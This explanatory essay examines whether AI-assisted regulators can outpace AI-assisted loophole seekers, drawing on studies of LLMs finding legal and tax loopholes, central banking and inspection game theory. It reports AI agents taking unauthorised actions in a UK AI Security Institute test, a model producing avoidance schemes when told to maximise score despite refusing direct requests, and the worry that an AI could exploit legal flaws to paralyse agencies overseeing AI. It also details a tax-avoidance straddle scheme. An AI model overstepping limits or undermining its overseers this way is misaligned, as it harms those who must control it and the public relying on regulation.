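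Liu and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. In each round, the model wrote several plans. After the round, a language model wrote a patch for every loophole that had worked and added it to the rules. A plan that broke an earlier patch received no points. Any other valid plan received half a point, or a full point if it beat the best score so far, plus up to one more point for its rank within the round.

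On average, the trained model's plans exploited 61.25% of the weaknesses that the historical amendments had closed. Of all the loopholes it found in these systems, 90.85% matched a real amendment. But when Liu and colleagues drew the same number of plans from the untrained model, without any patches or feedback, those plans found 53.75% of the weaknesses, so most of the ability was there before training.

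The model may have remembered some of the historical loopholes, since news reports, forums and policy documents had discussed them. In the drug-patent system, it first found the weakness that Congress closed in 2003, then the one that the Supreme Court restricted in 2013, and then some that Congress has only debated. It could have found them in this order through good legal reasoning, or because it had read the history of drug patents.

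The planted loopholes are a better test of whether the model was only remembering, because nobody had written about them. The trained model found about 52% of them in both the realistic and the invented settings. The untrained model found 44% in the realistic setting and 61% in the invented one, so training did not consistently help. Both results suggest that the model could do more than remember, although Liu and colleagues had made sure that the planted loopholes could be found.

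Multiplying the penalties by 20 delayed the model's first successful loophole but hardly changed how many it found in the end.

The model's own safeguards did little either. It often refused when asked outright for loopholes, but almost never when the task was to get the highest score. When Liu and colleagues asked it to review its own plans, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative. A manager could therefore receive an avoidance scheme without asking for one. The professional and ethical limits that Fleischer described work only if somebody recognizes the scheme as one to refuse.

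### A hundred rounds of patches

The main experiment lasted ten rounds. Liu and colleagues then ran five of the historical systems for 100 rounds to see whether the patches would eventually close every loophole.

| Rule system | Loopholes found | Patches added | Round with the best score (from 0) | Historical amendments matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 80% |
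| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 70% |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 80% |

Scores generally levelled off early, but the model kept finding loopholes until the end. Many later plans reused an old trick, reworded to satisfy the newest patch. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the patches, which often addressed whatever had visibly raised the score but not the underlying mechanism. China had the same problem when it banned synthetic cannabinoids one molecule at a time. Broader patches might have stopped the model from finding new loopholes, so the result reflects the regulator's weakness as well as the model's inventiveness.

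The patches also achieved more than one would expect from the number of loopholes. In three of the five systems, the model reached its best score within the first 13 rounds. By the last round, none of its plans passed in four of the systems, and 17% passed in the fifth, the airline system. This resembles the earlier case in which workarounds keep multiplying while total harm levels off. But we can't calculate a replacement rate from this experiment, because the model might have found just as many loopholes if nobody had patched anything.

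One airline plan in the simulation is partly evasion, although Liu and colleagues describe such strategies as technically compliant. The plan recommends "hidden city" tickets, where a traveller buys a cheap ticket to a distant city and gets off at the stopover. It also advises taking only hand luggage, since checked bags would go on to the final destination, and not linking a frequent-flyer account to the booking. Leaving out the account is the evasive part, because it hides the pattern of skipped flights from the airline. This one plan touched nine of the ten weaknesses that airlines later addressed.

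Gemini 3 Flash also judged whether each loophole matched a historical amendment. It agreed with the final human verdict on 93 of 100 sampled pairs, while two human reviewers agreed with each other on only 83, so the matching seems about as good as such matching can be. It is less certain that the plans would work outside the simulation, because no real airline or court had a chance to respond. Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence of a mechanism, not an estimate of economic damage.

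The study didn't test the strongest commercial models. Four other small models, one with only 4 billion parameters, found between 46% and 52% of the historical weaknesses, so a firm wouldn't need the best AI available to start looking for loopholes.

### Tax strategies written by AI

Tax lawyers can judge whether a scheme might work under real law, but their time is expensive. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) collects 36 known American tax strategies, mostly from a public list of transactions that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) treats as abusive. The public descriptions leave out the details, and an expert needed at least nine hours to reconstruct and check each strategy. Many such experts charge more than $1,000 an hour.

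Blair-Stanek and colleagues then gave two models the relevant law, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, and asked for a complete strategy. An expert gave full marks to 11 of the 36 strategies from OpenAI's o1-preview and 7 of the 36 from Anthropic's Claude 3.5. The task was considerably easier than a real adviser's, because the prompt contained only the laws that a known scheme had used, and an adviser has to find those laws among hundreds of thousands of pages.

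One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. It uses a common trust fund, which passes its gains and losses on to its investors, and a straddle, a pair of bets in which one side gains whatever the other loses. Suppose a taxpayer owns 90% of the fund, and one bet gains $100 while the other loses $100. The fund closes the losing bet first, and the taxpayer reports a $90 loss. Other investors then put in more money until the taxpayer's share has fallen to 20%. Later in the same tax year, the fund closes the winning bet, and the taxpayer reports a gain of only $20. The taxpayer can deduct a net loss of $70, although the bets cancelled out. The other investors report a net gain of $70, so the group saves tax only if those investors pay a lower rate than the taxpayer.

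The expert gave this strategy full marks too. But TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* quotes a later article in which Blair-Stanek and colleagues call it "probably a loser in court" and say it would likely have to be reported to the IRS. They still see it as a warning about the risk to tax revenue. A scheme that would lose in court can be worth trying because many taxpayers never face an audit. Under US law, a disclosed strategy with a "reasonable basis" may also escape penalties even if it fails.

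The models were worse at recognising bad strategies. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each of the 36 strategies so that the strategy no longer worked, then asked newer models whether it was at least legally arguable. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 of the broken strategies, Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Claude 4 accepted 20. When the same models graded complete strategies, their marks agreed only weakly with the expert's. For these models, at least, AI had made it easy to generate schemes but not to check them. That favours large firms and specialist promoters, who can pay someone to pick out the few that work. Better checking would bring tax planning within reach of many people who now pay the full amount of tax.

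These models are from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The results show that AI could already produce workable schemes then, and it can probably do more now.

### Legal zero-days

In computing, a zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker knows about it. Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, extend the term to law. A legal zero-day is a discovery about how one or more laws work. It must take effect immediately, without litigation or an official decision, and it must come from outside the legal system, so a disruptive new statute doesn't count. It must also seriously disrupt government or some other function of society, and take weeks or months to fix.

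Their main example is from Australia. Since 1901 the constitution had barred dual citizens from parliament, but nobody had fully worked out how this interacted with other countries' citizenship laws. In 2017 it emerged that some members were ineligible. The deputy prime minister had to step down, the government's majority was in danger, and the disruption lasted about 18 months.

An ordinary loophole lets someone escape a rule, while a legal zero-day can leave the regulator itself unable to act. In Ashby's terms, the zero-day removes some of the regulator's responses instead of adding disturbances. Sadler and Sherburn worry that an advanced AI system, or someone using one, could collect such flaws and use them to paralyse the agencies that oversee AI.

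In one study, lawyers planted serious flaws in real legislation to measure how well AI models could find them. One lawyer narrowed some definitions so that the law no longer covered conduct it was meant to ban. Six models then reviewed the altered texts as if advising Australia's parliamentary drafters. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, finding the flaw 10% of the time, while o4-mini managed less than 2%. The margin of error for the top score was 13.5 percentage points, so the ranking means little. No lawyers took the same test, so it is hard to say how far behind the models were. All six models date from April and May 2025, so the scores are more useful as a baseline than as a description of current AI.

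Low scores are less reassuring if someone can make many attempts. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of finding a flaw, 20 attempts would find it about 88% of the time. The true figure would be lower because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Someone would also have to sort the real flaw from the false alarms. Repeated attempts probably help explain why SocioHack's success rates look so much higher.

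### Testing a law before it takes effect

A legislature can use the same abilities to look for flaws before they do harm. Liu and colleagues suggest running a loophole-seeking model on proposed rules and having human experts check what it finds. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2022) had already proposed a similar tool for judges, called Shelter Check. They had in mind a US appeals court that ended a tax opinion with a two-paragraph check that it hadn't just approved "some sort of exotic tax shelter". That check covered only a few possibilities.

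In *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) translated a selection of American and European company and tax rules into a logic program. Their prototype starts with an American company that owns a patent, and it can create subsidiaries, transfer the patent or license it from one company to another. It tries many sequences of these steps and calculates the profit after tax.

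Fratrič and colleagues compared only the plans in which the group earned money in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland. Profits fell in sharp steps from one set of plans to the next, even though the underlying business was the same and each plan should have left roughly the same profit. Plans in the most profitable set used one Dutch tax provision about 2.9 times each, compared with 0.2 times in the next set. Another program then extracted a typical structure, in which an Irish company managed from Bermuda licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it to the others. This is the core of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", which multinationals used to avoid billions of dollars in tax from about 2000 to 2020.

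The prototype found a scheme that its builders already knew, in a small set of laws they had chosen to illustrate it. Coding a whole tax system would take far more work, and the language models of early 2025 weren't reliable enough to do it. GPT-4o had similar trouble in *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025), where it detected a known inconsistency in the US tax code with only one of three prompting methods. The paper recommends having language models translate the law and a logic program check it. Removing inconsistencies wouldn't remove every loophole, though. Two countries can each have a consistent rule about where a company is based, and a company can still count as based in neither.

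Testing a draft also protects it only for a while. Suppose a bill has 100 loopholes and an AI tool finds 61 of them, which the drafters close. A firm that runs the same tool after the bill passes will find little. A year later, a better tool can find 80 of the original 100, including the first 61. Firms can then use the other 19, unless the regulator runs the new tool first and can amend the law quickly. The amendments may contain loopholes of their own, as SocioHack's patches did. Legislators may also leave open some loopholes that lobbyists want to keep.

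Fratrič and colleagues want government or independent bodies to test every new law publicly, which could put pressure on legislators to act. But publishing a loophole also tells taxpayers about it. For this reason, Blair-Stanek and colleagues released only 5 of their 36 strategies, though they gave IRS researchers all of them. The IRS could use the full set to test its own tools, but receiving it doesn't show that the agency screens tax law with AI.

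### Simulated taxpayers

Regulators could also use AI to predict how people will respond to a rule. Zheng and colleagues made an early attempt in 2020 with the AI Economist, in which simulated workers and a simulated tax planner both learned by trial and error. The planner's final taxes produced more welfare than fixed taxes did.

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced these learners with language models. Up to 100 simulated workers, with incomes and backgrounds drawn from US census data, choose how many hours to work. A planner sets the tax rates, waits for the workers to adjust and tries again. With the seven federal income brackets, the planner's rates raised the simulation's measure of welfare 93% above its level under actual US rates. A direct search starting from the planner's rates raised it by 114%. These numbers depend on how the simulation defines welfare, so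 they don't forecast what the same taxes would do in America.

The timing results may be more useful to a regulator. When the planner changed taxes every 8 steps, welfare reached 62% of the best attainable level, because workers hadn't finished adapting and the planner was learning from misleading results. With 128 steps between changes, welfare reached 90%, and waiting longer brought no further gain. An AI regulator that can rewrite its rules every hour may still have to wait for people to respond before it knows whether a rule works.

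In another version, the workers elected the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept voting each other into office and left the third about 25% worse off. Regulated agents can respond to a rule by changing who writes it, as Kane's account of lobbying would predict.

Fratrič and colleagues consider simulations like the AI Economist naive because they leave out clever ways of not complying. The objection applies to Karten and colleagues' simulation, whose workers can work less or vote but can't turn their wages into company profits or find a new reading of the law. Such a simulation could help a government choose a tax rate, but it would be little help in predicting whether people will find a way not to pay it. An obvious next step would be to combine simulated taxpayers with a loophole-seeking model, though this would still cover only the responses the model could find.

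### Who gains more?

Even if both sides can use the same models, governments have advantages over firms looking for loopholes. A legislature can spend six months testing a draft in private, with as much computing power as it can pay for, before any firm sees the text. It decides who has to prove what in court, and it can set up specialist tribunals to handle large numbers of AI-written arguments. It can also require a license for an activity, which leaves less room for creative readings of the law. A government might also get access to the strongest models before anyone else.

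Once the law is public, the advantage shifts to firms. They can study every word of it while keeping their own plans secret. They can also adopt a new AI model the day it comes out, while an agency may first need a budget, a procurement process and legal clearance. Courts are slow as well, because judges have to apply a broad standard to new schemes one by one. AI could give thousands of people a plausible case to argue while they carry on with their schemes.

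Much existing law has never been thoroughly searched for loopholes, because hiring lawyers to do it would have cost more than the loopholes were worth. A government can test its new bills, but it can hardly retest all existing law at the same time. AI developers are a special case, because a loophole that lets a developer keep building stronger models also gives it a better tool for finding loopholes.

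In the earlier example of the replacement model, an agency had to close 25 workarounds a month to keep its backlog steady. If AI triples the number of independent discoveries, the agency has to close 75 or fall behind. AI could help officials find and analyse that many, but it can't shorten a parliamentary timetable. Britain's eight-day response to a tax scheme depended on ministers acting before Parliament did.

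Regulators therefore have the better chance where only a few firms need watching and the stakes are high enough to justify testing rules exhaustively and amending them quickly. Across ordinary tax, consumer and employment law, firms and individuals seem likely to gain more than regulators, at least until legislatures change how they work. SocioHack and the tax experiments fit this view but don't prove it, since neither tested firms using AI against a regulator that was also trying hard.

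### Central banks and AI traders

Central banks already face opponents who study them closely. Brunnermeier (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Jackson Hole conference of central bankers, that AI could make this contest lopsided. In standard economic models, one trader may know something another doesn't, but both describe the world in the same terms, so they can reduce the gap by talking, auditing or signing contracts. Brunnermeier describes a deeper gap, asymmetric understanding, in which one side can reliably predict how the other will respond, while the other side's best account of its opponent is systematically wrong. When the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, expert commentators took its 37th move in one game for a mistake and saw only later how strong it was.

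AI traders can learn from a central bank's public speeches, minutes and past decisions. The bank can't read the traders' decision rules, because training stores them as numbers that nobody can fully interpret. The difficulty of reading these rules also makes Lucas's problem worse. Economists usually deal with that problem by predicting people's new behaviour from their goals, but they may not know an AI trader's goals.

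Traders could use this advantage to force the bank to rescue them. Suppose several large funds borrow so much that a rise in interest rates would ruin them and set off a crisis. The bank may then have to keep rates low or lend to the funds, even if it had planned otherwise. Funds can already do this, but AI traders might calculate more exactly how much risk would guarantee a rescue. They might also take matching positions without communicating, which would leave no evidence of collusion. Like the Go commentators, the bank might understand the move only afterwards.

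Brunnermeier thinks finely tuned rules are a losing strategy against such opponents, because each added detail gives them something else to exploit. He thinks case-by-case discretion is little better, since AI can detect patterns in officials' decisions that the officials never announced. Like Haldane and Madouros, he favours simpler rules, but he wants them blunt, with no exceptions. Such rules burden good and bad risks alike, and he calls them a retreat.

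He also expects AI to end "constructive ambiguity", in which a central bank stays vague about whom it would rescue. Suppose a fund can take a risk that earns $10 million if the central bank rescues it and loses $15 million if it doesn't. If the bank says nothing but always rescues large funds, AI will find the pattern, and a large fund will take the risk. If the bank decides by a lottery with even odds, the fund would lose $2.5 million on average, so it has no reason to take the risk. Knowing the odds doesn't help, because nobody can predict the draw.

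The lottery deters funds only if they believe the bank will obey it. A bank that drew "no rescue" during a panic would face great pressure to draw again, and Brunnermeier himself argues that promises not to bail anyone out aren't credible. Blunt rules have weaknesses too. For example, banks got their conduits past the American leverage test.

Brunnermeier describes an extreme scenario, and he expects AI's benefits for finance to outweigh its dangers. The weakest step in the argument is the claim that traders would keep their advantage even if the central bank also used AI. The bank's AI could study traders' orders much as their AI studies the bank's speeches, especially if the law required traders to report their positions. AI traders may also misread one another, which would make it harder for them to set a trap together. Brunnermeier cites research in which simple learning algorithms coordinated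 more than language models did, so the danger may depend on which kind of AI traders use.

An AI trader might also break rules that its owner wanted it to follow. Brunnermeier describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, although the testers had switched off some safeguards. Banks could require human approval for large trades, but an approver who doesn't understand a trade can only guess whether to allow it. Brunnermeier also proposes that supervisors always have a more capable model than any the public can use. That might narrow the gap, but it would help less against a trading firm that had built a better model of its own.

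For governments that want to avoid blunt rules, Brunnermeier suggests that supervisors vet financial firms' AI models, as they vetted banks' own risk models under Basel II. But outsiders could hardly check the banks' models, and a trading system with billions of learned parameters would be even harder to check.

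## What would limit a regulator of unlimited intelligence?

A regulator that could outthink every firm would escape several of the problems described so far. It could search each draft rule for loopholes before publishing it. With enough computing power, it could also find the best rule in the cases that Hardt and colleagues proved too hard for any efficient method. But it would still lack facts that people kept to themselves, and it couldn't foresee a choice that someone made by rolling a die.

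*Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2020) describes three barriers to making policy by machine learning. From least to most serious, they are that there is too little data, that people change their behaviour when policy changes, and that people have no incentive to disclose what they know. More intelligence would help a good deal with the first two, but much less with the third.

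### Data and changed behaviour

As a rule of thumb, training a complex neural network takes about 10 million labelled examples. The United States has reliable quarterly figures for output, consumption and investment only since 1947, or 292 data points by the end of 2019. Economists often discard those from before the early 1980s because the economy has changed so much. A central bank can't produce more recessions to learn from, the way a chess program can play millions of games against itself.

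Fernández-Villaverde illustrates the Lucas critique with an airline that has learned from past sales how many passengers will pay for business class. If the airline then gives some of them a better chance of a free upgrade, they become less willing to pay. To predict how much less, the airline needs a model of what passengers want and how much risk they will accept.

Both arguments have weakened since 2020. Fernández-Villaverde treated machine learning as "an exercise in massive data fitting", but general-purpose AI systems can now reason about causes and incentives. A system that understands why a bank might move loans off its balance sheet doesn't need 10 million examples of banks doing so. Fernández-Villaverde also acknowledged that machine learning could help estimate models of people's motives.

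It is harder to check whether such reasoning is right. A government can test a new kind of school on a few thousand children, but the test won't show what happens to teachers' pay when every school changes. Nor can it experiment freely with a national interest rate. A superhuman regulator would presumably make better guesses than people and need fewer trials, but it would still discover some of its mistakes only after applying a policy to everyone.

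### Knowledge that people have no reason to share

Fernández-Villaverde illustrates the disclosure barrier with the economics department at the University of Pennsylvania. Each year, about 32 professors say which courses they would like to teach, and someone with a spreadsheet can find the best timetable in a couple of hours. But a professor who wouldn't much mind teaching a large new course has no reason to say so, because the extra work brings no extra pay and it is easier to ask for a small class on an old topic.

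The department could instead ask professors to name a price for each course, but a professor who thinks colleagues dislike large classes would ask for more than the work is worth. A faster computer wouldn't help, because it would only find the best timetable for false preferences. Fernández-Villaverde admits a scheme that rewards honesty might exist, but expects it to be too complicated for anything much larger than a timetable. A regulator of unlimited intelligence could handle the complexity, but the professors would have to trust a scheme they didn't understand.

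This argument goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek. In the 1940s, supporters of central planning argued that a well-informed board could direct a whole economy. Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place" and never exists in one place. A shipper, for example, earns a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half-empty. Official statistics lose such details because they lump together things that differ in location or quality. Prices let people use one another's knowledge without collecting it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why.

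Hayek was mainly concerned with whether knowledge could reach the centre. Fernández-Villaverde stresses that the people who have it may also gain by withholding it or lying. The economist Leonid Hurwicz made this problem part of the mathematical theory of economic planning. A scheme is "incentive-compatible" if each person does best by reporting honestly when everyone else is honest.

Fernández-Villaverde concludes that markets under simple rules will remain better than planning by AI, and *Has Machine Learning Rendered Simple Rules Obsolete?* (2021) extends the argument to legal rules. That conclusion is about finding the best use of a society's resources, whereas a regulator may only need to keep one outcome within bounds. A government that wants to halve a pollutant can issue permits for half the current tonnage and let factories trade them. It doesn't need to know what the cut would cost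 each factory, but it does have to measure the pollution.

### What honesty costs

The revelation principle shows how little even a very clever regulator could add by using an ingenious auction or a long negotiation to get the truth out of people. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, explain it by imagining any bargaining game in which each player has settled on the best strategy, given what the others do. A mediator could replace the game by asking each player privately for the facts, working out what that player would have done, and carrying out the result. A player who could gain by lying to the mediator could also have gained by changing strategy in the original game. Since everyone was already playing their best strategy, nobody gains by lying.

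Any result that a regulator can get from a complicated game is therefore also available from a scheme in which no one gains by lying. If no such scheme can achieve a result, no other scheme can either, whoever designs it. To get honest answers, the scheme must still pay people enough to give up an advantage or threaten them with something worse.

Myerson and Satterthwaite used the principle to calculate how much of the gain from a simple trade is lost because people need a reason to report their values honestly. A seller owns one object, and the seller and a potential buyer each know only what it is worth to them. Suppose each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer values the object more in half of all cases, by an average of 1/3, so an all-knowing planner who made every worthwhile sale would produce an average gain of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

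Now suppose the buyer and seller name prices simultaneously and, if the buyer's price is higher, trade at the midpoint. The seller has a reason to overstate the object's value, and the buyer has a reason to understate it. In the solution that Myerson and Satterthwaite take from earlier work, the seller asks for two-thirds of their own value plus 1/4, and the buyer offers two-thirds of their own value plus 1/12. If the object is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48. The sale fails, although it would have produced a gain of 0.2.

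Under these strategies, a sale happens only when the buyer's value for the object exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary, unsubsidised scheme has a higher average gain.

| Scheme | When a sale takes place | Average gain | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-knowing planner | The buyer values the object more | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best voluntary scheme without a subsidy | The buyer values it at least 1/4 more | 9/64 | 84% |
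| Fixed price of 1/2 | The seller values it below 1/2 and the buyer above | 1/8 | 75% |

The best scheme misses about 44% of worthwhile sales but only 16% of the gain, because the sales it misses are the least valuable ones. Even a fixed price, which requires no reports from anyone, does fairly well. *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) proves that if the buyer's and seller's values follow the same distribution, a price equal to the average value secures at least half of the full gain. The loss disappears as the number of traders grows. The limit is therefore modest in this case, and it matters most when a regulator deals with a few firms.

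A regulator willing to spend money can avoid the loss altogether. It could pay the seller whatever the object is worth to the buyer, and charge the buyer whatever it is worth to the seller. Neither person's report would affect their own price, so neither would have a reason to lie, and every worthwhile sale would go ahead. The regulator would pay the difference, which averages 1/6, the same as the average gain from trade. No smaller subsidy would work. The traders receive this money, so it isn't wasted, but someone else has to provide it.

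A regulator could also get around this limit by compelling people to take part. Some schemes make every worthwhile sale without a subsidy, but some people would refuse to join them. In this example, a seller who valued the object at 1 and a buyer who valued it at 0 would together expect to lose 1/6 by taking part. Unlike a marketplace, a state with powers to tax and fine people can force them to accept such losses. The theorem therefore rules out perfect control only if it must be both voluntary and free of subsidy.

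The result also requires the buyer's and seller's values to be independent and to come from overlapping ranges in which every value is possible. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale. Myerson and Satterthwaite also assume that traders care only about their average gain. *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, by Garratt and Pycia, shows that two people can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough, or if their wealth has a large enough effect on what they will pay.

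### Watching instead of asking

Regulators can sometimes get information without asking the people or firms they regulate. The Danish tax authority knows almost everyone's wages because employers report them. Satellites, meters and payment records can similarly replace a firm's own account of what it did.

In Khaleej Times' *Would AI-enabled communism work?*, the economist Daron Acemoglu takes Hayek's argument to imply that even an all-powerful language model couldn't cope with dispersed knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, think AI weakens that argument by turning local know-how into data that a head office can copy, and by letting the head office process far more of it. This shift began long before today's AI. In the 1980s a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. In 1987 Walmart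 began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite, so that managers there could see sales of each product as they happened.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model helps separate the effects of processing power from those of incentives. A head office adds value by coordinating local sites, but local managers put in more effort when they own their sites. In an example firm with 100 sites, a manager working alone produces 20% of what the same effort would produce with the head office. If the head office can process information from only half the sites, coordination must make effort about 2.4 times as productive for the model to guarantee that central ownership is better. If it can process information from all the sites, 1.2 times is enough. Unlimited processing power doesn't reduce the figure to 1, because managers who own nothing still have less reason to learn what their customers want.

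The retail examples are also easier than most regulation, because Walmart collects sales data from its own tills, while a regulator depends on firms that may have a reason to hide information. A carmaker that knows how a regulator measures emissions, for example, can prepare the car for the test. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge other gaps, including rare events with little data and unusual personal preferences, but expect them to shrink as AI improves. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could also bring knowledge from the centre to local decision-makers. A restaurant owner with AI could forecast demand as well as a large chain does, and so would need a head office less.

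Surveillance can record what people do more easily than what they would have done under a different rule. It also can't record an idea that nobody has had yet, so a regulator that saw everything might still learn of a new workaround only when its inventor did. Seeing everything would bring the regulator closer to perfect control, but many people would consider the loss of privacy a serious harm in itself.

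### One inspection for ten sites

Some facts stay hidden because regulators can't look everywhere. Suppose a firm has ten identical sites and chooses one at random to break the rules. If a regulator can inspect only one site, it has a one-in-ten chance of catching the firm, whichever site it picks. A superhuman regulator would do no better than a clerk, even if it knew everything about the firm's past. To improve its odds, it would need more inspectors, or instruments that could watch several sites at once.

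People are often bad at behaving randomly, so a clever opponent can exploit patterns in their choices. In *Impulsivity and Emotional Dysregulation Predict Choice Behavior During a Mixed-Strategy Game*, volunteers played a matching game against a computer that searched their past choices for patterns. A volunteer who chose randomly enough could still win about half the rounds. Firms can randomize more easily by using a random-number generator.

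The regulator can also choose at random. If it inspects one of ten sites this way, it has a one-in-ten chance of catching even a firm far cleverer than itself, which may be enough to deter the firm. *Applications of Inspection Games* describes passengers who can pay a fare or risk a fine. If the fare is €3 and the fine is €60, checking one passenger in 20 makes the average cost of dodging equal to the fare, and checking more often makes dodging cost more than paying. With one inspection for ten sites, a penalty of more than ten times the gain from a violation should deter anyone who weighs up the average result.

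Perfect compliance is possible even when the chance of catching a violator is low, but it then depends on harsh penalties that the regulator can collect. A larger fine may not deter a firm that would go bankrupt anyway, or someone who expects a single violation to put them out of the regulator's reach.

Inspectors also have to decide when to come. Game theorists began studying this problem in the 1960s for arms control, according to *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995). *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyzes an inspector with a limited number of visits and a firm that can count them. Suppose the inspector can visit once in two months, and the firm gains 1 from a successful violation but loses 1 if it violates while the inspector is there. An inspector who always comes in the first month lets the firm violate safely in the second.

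The inspector's best strategy is to visit in the first month with probability 1/3 and otherwise in the second. A firm that violates immediately then gains 1 two times out of three and loses 1 the rest of the time, for an average gain of 1/3. A firm that waits can violate safely only if the visit has already happened, which also gives it an average gain of 1/3. If the penalty rises from 1 to 8, the best probability of an early visit falls to 1/10, and so does the firm's average gain. Greater intelligence would not help either side improve on these results.

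Von Stengel proved that the best schedule doesn't depend on how many violations the inspector has already missed, so an inspector can follow it without knowing that number. He also found that the inspector gains by committing to the random schedule in advance, because the firm then obeys the law as long as any visits remain. A regulator should therefore avoid letting firms know that it has used up its inspections for the year.

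### Predicting a rational opponent

A regulator might fail to learn firms' habits over time, even though most firms don't act at random. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved that in some games even perfectly rational players fail to learn to predict each other's behavior.

Their example is matching pennies. Players A and B each show heads or tails, and A wins if the coins match while B wins if they don't. The prizes are different snacks, so neither player knows how much the other wants each one. Suppose A studies the earlier rounds and predicts that B will probably show tails. A's best choice is then to show tails too. But if B is also good at predicting, B foresees this and shows heads, so A's prediction was wrong.

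Both players could predict well only if at least one of them were choosing at random and the other knew the odds. A rational player chooses at random only when both options look exactly equally good. If B thinks A will show heads with probability 12.7%, B's tastes in snacks would have to make both options exactly equally good at that probability. Tastes can vary by tiny amounts, so the chance of this is zero.

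This simple version assumes that the players think only about the current round. Foster and Young proved that the problem remains when players look ahead, whatever learning method they use. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and large errors keep occurring in some fraction of the rounds.

The theorem shows only that some player fails to predict the other, and that player may be the firm. It also applies to a particular kind of conflict, in which one side wants to match the other's choice and the other side wants to avoid a match. An inspector looking for a hidden violation is in that position, but an aviation regulator and an airline both want to prevent crashes. Foster and Young also cite an earlier result in which players learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs give at least a little weight to the strategy the other is using.

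The most important assumption for a regulator is that each player learns only from what the other does. A regulator can also interview a firm's staff or read its emails, and if the firm relies on AI agents, the regulator might be able to examine those too. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that AI agents may be able to read one another's source code before choosing a move, which humans can't do. But they also note that it is hard to identify the goals of today's AI systems by examining their internals. Even if a regulator could fully understand an agent's code, that code might call a random-number generator, in which case the regulator would learn the probability of each choice but not which one the agent will make.

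Foster and Young mention that the players' average behaviour can look perfectly regular to an outside observer. A tax authority might therefore forecast quite well how many firms will cheat without knowing which ones. Such a forecast is enough to set budgets and inspection rates, but not to stop a particular firm whose violation would do enormous damage.

### Opponents who never forget

A regulator could give up on prediction and keep the rules that work best. Computer scientists judge such learning by "regret", the difference between the learner's total loss and the loss from the best fixed choice. The usual measure assumes that the opponent would have done the same things whatever the learner chose. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) argues that this makes little sense when the opponent reacts. It defines "policy regret", which compares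 the learner's loss with the loss it would have had if it had made one fixed choice from the start and the opponent had responded to that choice.

They then proved that no learning method can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent who remembers the whole past. The proof is short. Suppose a regulator starts with a strict rule or a lenient one, with equal probability. Its opponent punishes it in every later round if it started with the strict rule, and never punishes it otherwise. Over 1,000 rounds at a loss of 1 per round, the regulator expects to lose about 500, but it would have lost nothing if it had started with the lenient rule and kept it. Learning can't help, because the first choice determines the losses and the regulator makes it before receiving any information. Under the usual measure, its regret would be zero, since changing the rule in any later round would have made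 no difference.

For any one opponent, some regulator would do well, such as one that happened to know about the grudge. The theorem therefore rules out a learning method that works against every opponent, but it doesn't show that any particular opponent is uncontrollable. Few real firms would punish a regulator forever over its first decision, because that would cost them money and their managers change.

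Arora and colleagues also proved a more encouraging result for opponents with limited memory. The regulator keeps each rule in force for a long period and judges it by the average result. For example, if firms react only to the last three months and each rule lasts 30 months, the previous rule affects only a tenth of the evidence. When the regulator chooses from a fixed list of rules, policy regret grows no faster than the number of rounds to the power of 2/3. Eight times as many rounds then bring at most about four times as much regret, so the average regret per round keeps getting smaller. But however quickly the regulator can think, it must leave bad rules in place long enough to judge them.

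*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) treats an opponent's memory as ranging from none to the entire past. People's memories are limited, but some effects of a rule far outlast anyone's memory of it. Chinese users kept using the VPNs they had got for Instagram, and DeepSeek kept its software for slower chips. In such cases, a regulator can't return to where it started and try another rule. It has to get the first decision right by reasoning, or test the rule on a scale small enough that a mistake does little harm.

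## Would an adaptive society outpace a single superhuman controller?

A superhuman controller wins if it keeps the outcomes it cares about within bounds, even if people never stop finding workarounds. How much evasion it can tolerate depends on its goal. If it wants unpaid tax to stay below 10% of the tax due, people could invent fifty new schemes a month without defeating it, as long as few people used them. Similarly, China's censors get much of what they want even though some people use VPNs. But if the controller wants nobody ever to release an engineered virus, a single release in fifty years defeats it.

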